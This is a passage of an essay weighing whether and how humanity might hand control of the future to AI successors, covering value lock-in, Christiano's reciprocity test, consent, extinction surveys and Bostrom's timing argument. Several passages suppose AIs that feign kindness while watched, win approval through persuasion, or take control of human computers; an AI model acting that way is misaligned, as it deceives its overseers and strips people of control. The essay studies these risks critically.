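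AIs are starting to take part in that training too. Anthropic reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and humans supervised the research. Leading a research task is also different from deciding what the next model should care about. An AI that makes a training run cheaper may have no effect on the resulting model's values, while one that writes the training examples or grades the answers could have a large effect. The figure is a reason to find out which of these tasks Claude leads, but it would be rash to conclude from a six-month trend that humans will end up with no say.

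### Drift against lock-in

In the chain experiment, the ideologies that lasted best came with orders to copy the text word for word. Exact copying could also preserve values. Suppose an AI stores each of its values in three places, each copy has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong in a generation, and the errors are independent. If the AI corrects any copy that differs from the other two, it will lose a value only when at least two copies fail in the same generation, which has about a 0.03 per cent chance of happening. About 97 per cent of its values would then survive a hundred generations, compared with 37 per cent without the repairs.

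In 2022 Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that advanced AI could preserve an institution's goals for millions of years. Human institutions drift because their members die and their successors interpret the founders differently, but an AI institution could keep digital copies of its original members and consult them whenever there was doubt.

Perfect copying would eliminate only the transmission term. The thousand uploads were copied perfectly, and selection still replaced almost all of them. To stop selection as well, somebody would have to prevent the fitter minds from spreading, or tax them until they had no advantage. Bostrom proposed a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, which could do this everywhere. A singleton might be a democratic world government or a tyrant, but either would need enough power to overrule everyone, and the values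 it enforced would have no competitors.

Values locked in today would include our mistakes. If Americans had locked in their values in 1958, nearly all of them would still disapprove of interracial marriage. No generation knows all its errors; if it did, it would presumably have corrected some of them. A mind whose values couldn't change at all would also be unable to learn that they were wrong.

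People have tried to bind later majorities by locking a few rules into a constitution and leaving the rest open. The American constitution of 1787 protected slave traders by barring Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and it barred any amendment to that rule until then. Germany's constitution of 1949 forbids any amendment that would abandon the principle of human dignity, to protect people from later majorities.

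Selection acts on ways of reasoning as well as on values. This is a problem for the compromise of preserving our ways of revising values while letting the values themselves change. A lineage that always found good arguments for taking more resources would tend to grow, and each step might look reasonable to its members.

Drift is also easier to undo than lock-in. If a value becomes rare, the people or AIs who still hold it can argue for it, and someone might revive it from a written record even after the last of them has gone. After a perfect lock-in, nobody can reopen the question. I think this is a good reason to accept a fair amount of drift in what successors admire or enjoy, and to strictly protect only a few things that would be very hard to get back. The clearest example is the survival of the people already here, since a later generation that regretted killing them could not bring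 them back.

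## How a handover could be judged and decided

Unlike a government that loses an election, humans who handed control of the future to AIs might never get a chance to win it back. Before a handover, they would therefore need to know what the AIs would do with that control. They would also have to decide whose agreement was necessary.

### What makes a good successor

In his 2018 essay "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?", Paul Christiano asks whether we could be glad to leave the universe to an AI that wasn't trying to do what we want. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 1, a good successor has to make the future at least nine-tenths as good as an aligned AI would. Christiano is thinking mostly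 about other stars and galaxies, so an AI could meet his definition and still treat the people on Earth badly.

He guessed that letting unaligned AIs pursue their own goals would recover about a quarter of the value we lose by failing to align them, but he thought more reflection might lower that figure to zero or raise it above 90 per cent. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that many people rate such AIs too low because they imagine a paperclip maximiser. The evidence for this is an informal Twitter poll, and even if people do picture these AIs wrongly, the AIs could still be bad.

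Sympathy for an AI is poor evidence that it would be a good successor, because an AI that can suffer might still want to fill the galaxies with something worthless. Christiano worries that compassionate people will start by caring about an AI's welfare and end up approving of whatever it chooses to do. He finds it just as accurate to compare AIs to corporations as to our children, which is how such people often think of them. We can imagine AIs making strange art among the stars, as our children might, or maximising profits there like an automated PepsiCo.

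### The reciprocity test

Christiano still thinks that some unaligned AIs would be good successors, and he argues for this from the golden rule. Suppose that many civilisations in the universe each face a 10 per cent chance of extinction from building AI. They could avoid it by swapping worlds. Each would simulate a planet on which intelligent life evolves and then hand its own world to the creatures in the simulation. But selfish civilisations would accept a new world without giving up their old one, so each civilisation needs a test:

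1. Run the simulation until its inhabitants have almost reached our level of technology.
2. Watch how they make the relevant choices, and work out whether they would give their own world to creatures who passed this same test.
3. If they would, show them the real world and let them take over. If they wouldn't, start again with another simulation.

Christiano adds that we can't be certain we aren't in someone else's simulation. If we are, somebody may be testing our generosity now. He admits that the plan is "completely insane" and a hopeless way to build an AI. He uses it to show that we could have good reason to trust a mind that nobody had aligned with us.

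The test could fail in several ways. Creatures who suspected they were being watched could pretend to be kind, and creatures who really were kind might change once they had power. The creatures would also have to judge others in simulations of their own, who would have to judge others in turn, and no computer could run the whole series. The testers would have to predict much of it, which one reader of the essay thought might be about as hard as aligning an AI. The experiment would also be cruel, because evolution involves so much hunger, disease and early death. Finally, a civilisation might be willing to hand over its world only because it cared little about its own future, and it might then do nothing worthwhile with ours.

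The test is also hard to adapt to today's AIs. They learned from human text, so a promise to follow the golden rule would be weak evidence of what they would do. A more practical test would be to give an AI some power over weaker systems and watch how it behaves when it believes nobody is checking. This would expose an AI that abused its power carelessly, but it might miss one that waited for a better opportunity.

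### When an AI can win us over

Companies can train an AI to seem sympathetic. Christiano imagines an automated PepsiCo that is better than humans at seeming human, in a world where anyone who doubts its goodness looks like a moral monster. The users who persuaded OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o had become attached to its manner, but they could infer little from that manner about what it would do with more power.

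Approval is useful evidence only if bad candidates usually fail to get it. Suppose one AI in ten would be a good successor, and people approve of 90 per cent of the good ones. If they also approve of 10 per cent of the bad ones, an AI that wins approval has a 50 per cent chance of being good. But if the bad ones are persuasive enough to win approval 80 per cent of the time, that chance falls to 11 per cent, barely above the 10 per cent chance of picking a good one at random.

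In a YouGov poll (2026), 83 per cent of Americans agreed with Pope Leo that AI cannot know what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. That scepticism could lead to the opposite mistake, cruelty to an AI that can suffer, which also worries Christiano. Both mistakes are easier to avoid if people treat an AI's welfare and its fitness to rule as separate questions.

### Why one vote may not be enough

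In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström wants people's informed consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority.

A majority vote is enough for most decisions. People who lose a vote on taxes accept the result partly because they can try to reverse it, but people who voted against an irreversible handover and lost could never reverse it. Nearly a third of the world's people are under 18 and normally couldn't vote, though they would live with the result for longest. Later generations couldn't vote either, and they might have wanted to govern themselves. A majority also has no right to give away other people's lives, so even an overwhelming vote could at most authorise a change in who governs.

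Repeated votes also favour a handover, because it is irreversible and needs to pass only once. Suppose people oppose a handover, but a scare or a clever campaign gives each yearly vote a 5 per cent chance of passing anyway. Over 20 years, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one vote will pass. If a handover needed three successful votes in a row, any particular run of three would have only a 1 in 8,000 chance of passing by accident. That assumes the accidents are independent, which they would not be if a persuasive AI campaigned every year.

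People would also have to know what they were agreeing to. In an undated poll by the research company Public First, 44 per cent of Americans didn't know that leading AI laboratories were trying to create superintelligence, and 23 per cent thought trying was a good idea.

### What people say in surveys

Torres claims that virtually all of the roughly 8.3 billion people on Earth don't want AI or digital posthumans to take over. Nobody seems to have surveyed people directly on whether they would accept AI successors, let alone worldwide. The closest evidence is about people's views on building advanced AI, and most of it comes from Americans.

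*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis and Ladak, 2024) reports that in 2023, 63 per cent of American adults supported banning AI smarter than humans and 69 per cent supported banning sentient AI, while 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI. These views are compatible, since someone may want to protect a being that exists but prefer that nobody create it. The answers are more than three years old, however, and AI has changed a great deal since.

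More recent surveys show more ambivalence. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. Americans who knew more about AI were more likely to call the risks a good reason not to develop it. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, so it is worth looking at other polls too. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison poll (2026), 66 per cent agreed at least somewhat that AI would let humanity push beyond its current limits, and 64 per cent that it would make it too difficult to say what is human. Yet almost half disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits. Many Americans seem open to using AI to go beyond human limits, as transhumanists hope, but that is very different from wanting AI to replace them.

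### How bad people think extinction would be

Experiments on attitudes to human extinction come closer to the question. In a small American survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, 78 per cent of people said extinction would be bad. The researchers then asked other people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers asked those who did whether the difference between the first two outcomes was greater than the difference between the last two. People who think the second difference is greater find extinction uniquely bad, because they consider losing the last fifth of humanity worse than losing the first four-fifths.

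Some groups answered different versions of the question. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people unable to have children but killed nobody. In a third, people were reminded that survivors could go on to have a long future, and in a fourth, they were told that this future would be better than today in every way. The table shows how many people in each group found extinction uniquely bad.

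| Version | British sample | American sample | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
| People can't have children | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
| Reminder of the long future | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| Survivors reach a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The usual interpretation is that people think first of the victims and only later of the lost future. The infertility version is the most relevant to peaceful replacement because nobody would die in the catastrophe. More than 80 per cent of people in both countries still ranked universal infertility as the worst of the three outcomes, so most people see something bad in a peaceful end to humanity. But in the American sample, removing the deaths from the scenario did not clearly change how many people found extinction uniquely bad.

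None of these versions included successors. In the utopian version, the researchers said that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. AI successors might preserve much of both, so we can't infer from the results how people would judge a world where humans were gone but AIs still read their books.

The data also predate the recent progress in AI. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked similar questions of 436 Americans and 143 Chinese people in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. Between 66 and 70 per cent of each group said that extinction in the next century would be bad, 6 to 9 per cent said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The share who called it bad is lower than in 2019, but the earlier survey offered only two answers, so this isn't evidence that people now mind less. On average, respondents thought extinction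 would be bad even if nobody suffered.

The loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations were among the reasons people endorsed most strongly. A successionist could answer the first by promising that AIs would continue that progress, and might even claim that AIs are the future generations. Adding flourishing AI successors to the experiment would be a useful and inexpensive way to test whether people accept those answers.

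### The cost of waiting

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objects to waiting when people are unsure, because people die in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence could cure their diseases and reverse ageing. To the slogan that everyone dies if anyone builds it, he replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation.

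His simplest calculation counts only the years that people now alive can expect to live. Without superintelligence they have about 40 years left on average. If medicine kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, they could expect about 1,400. Let x be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching it increases life expectancy if

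(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, giving people 60, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Those figures assume a choice between launching now and never launching. Someone who can wait should compare the safety gained with the lives lost. On Bostrom's figure of 40 years, about 2.5 per cent of people die in a year of waiting. Suppose the risk from launching is 20 per cent, and a year's work cuts it by a tenth, to 18 per cent. A person who waits has a 97.5 per cent chance of living through the year and then an 82 per cent chance of surviving the launch. Her overall chance is about 80 per cent, the same as if she hadn't waited. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls to 45, waiting raises her chance from 50 per cent to nearly 54.

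In Bostrom's fuller models, the best delay is often short. He expects researchers to learn the most about safety just after they can study the finished system, so he recommends moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years. Researchers should decide when to end the pause by testing the system, not by choosing a date in advance. He also warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work into secret military programmes, require oppressive enforcement, or turn into a permanent ban.

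The best launch date differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old can wait ten years with about a 1 per cent chance of dying, while most people with a life expectancy of five years would die in that time. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving priority to the worst off would bring the date forward.

Häggström finds this reckless. He objects that Bostrom leaves out everyone who isn't born yet, although Bostrom made his name by arguing that the far future matters enormously. Häggström also thinks Bostrom mistakes what people want. He says an ordinary person would scorn even a 1 per cent risk of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. That is a guess, and one of his readers replied that he would take 1 per cent and think seriously about 20. But Häggström's complaint that the paper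 never mentions consent is fair. A patient chooses surgery for herself, whereas launching a superintelligence would impose its risks on everyone, including people who feel well.

Bostrom can say that he never claimed to cover everything. In the preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he left the interests of future generations for later work that might never get done. In the discussion below the paper, a reply that appears to be his adds that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct. Häggström considers this defence too convenient, because politicians may read the conclusion and skip the qualification.

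The argument does not support replacing humanity. Bostrom's patient has the operation because she hopes to wake up. If AIs took her place, she would lose her 1,400 years, so by the same calculation she should refuse.

### Now, later or after long thought

Handing over immediately would bring any benefits soonest, but people would have to judge successors before tests for doing so exist. Improving humans first might produce wiser judges. Bostrom says that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest having genetically engineered geniuses guide the world through the creation of superintelligence. Producing them by embryo selection would take at least a generation, and they might be no kinder than the rest of us. Toby Ord recommends in *The Precipice* that humanity first make itself safe and then undertake a "long reflection" on what future would be best before doing anything irreversible.

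A century of reflection would outlast nearly everyone now alive. If it also postponed cures for a century, about 6 billion people would die in that time at the present rate. But people could use AI to develop medicines while they reflect on whether AIs should replace us. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments would make a longer wait worthwhile. He says that if they cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, a 50-year wait might lead to no more deaths than a wait of under ten years would without them. One reader complained that he never estimates how likely such treatments are without superintelligence. That likelihood matters a great deal, because the treatments would remove most of the conflict between saving the living and taking time to think.

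Christiano would rather build an aligned AI than an unaligned one, even if the unaligned one would probably be a good successor. With an aligned AI, people could still choose a successor later, after more thought, whereas a successor already in control might not give that choice back. He treats a good successor as a backup plan in case alignment proves too hard. If alignment is possible, this seems to me the best of the proposals, because an aligned AI could help sick people before philosophers agree about succession. But it depends on whoever controls the AI allowing that reflection to happen and not using the AI to lock in their own values.

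### Whether coexistence could last

Humans might avoid the choice by living alongside posthumans or AIs. Torres thinks this would be temporary. Once digital beings ran the world, they would not need human workers, soldiers or advice, but humans would still take up land and energy. The digital beings would push humans aside, then deprive them of power, and finally get rid of them. On this view, anyone who works towards a world run by digital posthumans is working towards human extinction, whatever they intend.

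The argument shows that usefulness won't protect us, but people keep many things alive that are of no use to them. Property rights might help, because AIs that trade with each other need secure ownership. If each generation of AIs expects a more capable one to follow, it also has a reason to support a rule against robbing the obsolete. But societies have often protected property carefully while denying some people that protection, as the American slave states did. AIs could likewise protect each other's property but not ours.

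Laws could go further than property rights by guaranteeing people land, energy and safety whether or not they could pay. Courts already protect babies and severely disabled people who could never defend themselves, but only because officials with power are willing to enforce the law. After a handover, legal protection would last only as long as enough AIs supported it. Such laws would be worth writing while humans still decide what AIs learn to respect.

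Torres also writes as if posthumans would all want the same thing. If their values differed, some might love humans, want to study us or think it wrong to harm us. People disagree about wilderness, yet they have set aside about a sixth of the world's land for nature. But friendly posthumans would need to be strong enough to protect us from the rest, as Carlsmith warned about any balance of power.

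AIs would give up almost nothing by leaving humans a tiny share of the available resources. But Yudkowsky has pointed out that they would still need a reason to do it. The Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's light. The same fraction of a billionaire's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and he won't give that to a stranger merely because he can afford it. So the small size of the share helps us only if AIs have the slight concern for us that Christiano thinks possible. AIs might also see humans as a danger, since people who had built one superintelligence could build a rival. They could deal with that by controlling our computers, which is much less drastic than killing us.

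Torres is right that coexistence would be insecure if it rested only on humans' usefulness to AIs or on AIs' goodwill, but wrong that it must end in extinction. It could last a very long time if AIs had modest concern for humans and supported laws that maintained it. Humans might then be safe and rich but have no power to change how their world was run.

### If nobody dies

After only three weeks in San Francisco, Teslo described how calmly some AI builders expect a handover. The man from a big laboratory who foresaw permanent rule by a benevolent AI told her that this was still much better than his greatest fear, that we might all die. She found such thinking common, along with estimates of a 10 per cent or higher chance of human extinction. These are impressions from conversations, and she grants that people who build a technology are not especially good at predicting its effects. But she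 found hardly any explanation of what democracy would mean in such a world, how people would remain useful to each other, or when most of humanity would give its consent.

The builder's comparison makes AI rule look good because almost anything is better than everyone dying. If a third possibility exists, such as slower development with people still in charge, AI rule has to be better than that too. The builder saw no third possibility because he thought nothing could stop superintelligence. Where people do have a choice, control succession needs its own justification.

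In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and stress that people can have it at one level and lack it at another. Under a benevolent AI, a woman could choose her work, her friends and her garden, and succeed at all of them more often than now, yet have no say in whether humanity settled other planets or changed its laws. The paper cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes AIs that dominate people, AIs that leave them unable to get what they want, and AIs that play the key role in deciding humanity's future. A benevolent AI might do only the last of these, which Bales calls disenfranchisement.

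Letting an AI run things would be an ordinary and perhaps sensible kind of delegation if people could take power back from it. Defenders can reply that patients already trust surgeons and governments let central banks set interest rates, but a patient can change surgeons, and a parliament can change the law that governs its central bank. If people couldn't take power back from an AI, even an excellent ruler would leave them with no remedy when its judgement was wrong or its values drifted. People under colonial rule were entitled to govern themselves even when their governors ran honest courts and built good railways.

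Permanent AI rule could be justified if people would almost certainly destroy themselves when left in charge of their own future. Even then, the argument justifies giving AI only as much power as it needs to prevent the disaster. An AI that stopped nuclear wars and otherwise left politics alone would take much less control from people than one that arranged the world as it saw fit, which is roughly what Alexander proposes.

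AIs might have moral claims of their own. Chin and colleagues discuss the philosopher Sven Nyholm's point that control over others isn't always good, since slavery is a form of control. If an AI is conscious, people may have no right to own it or decide everything it does. But a right to run its own life would not entitle it to control people.

People may never get to vote on a handover. In a survey of experts by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), 56 per cent expected that AI, once it is much more advanced, will influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activities and decisions. Many wrote that most people would passively accept this. Accepting each convenient service as it arrives is a weak form of consent to the overall change, particularly if people can no longer live without these services. Torres thinks the advocates of AI rule have hardly considered how the change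 would happen, and warns that many people might not accept it quietly. Anyone who wants a peaceful handover therefore has a practical as well as a moral reason to ask people first.
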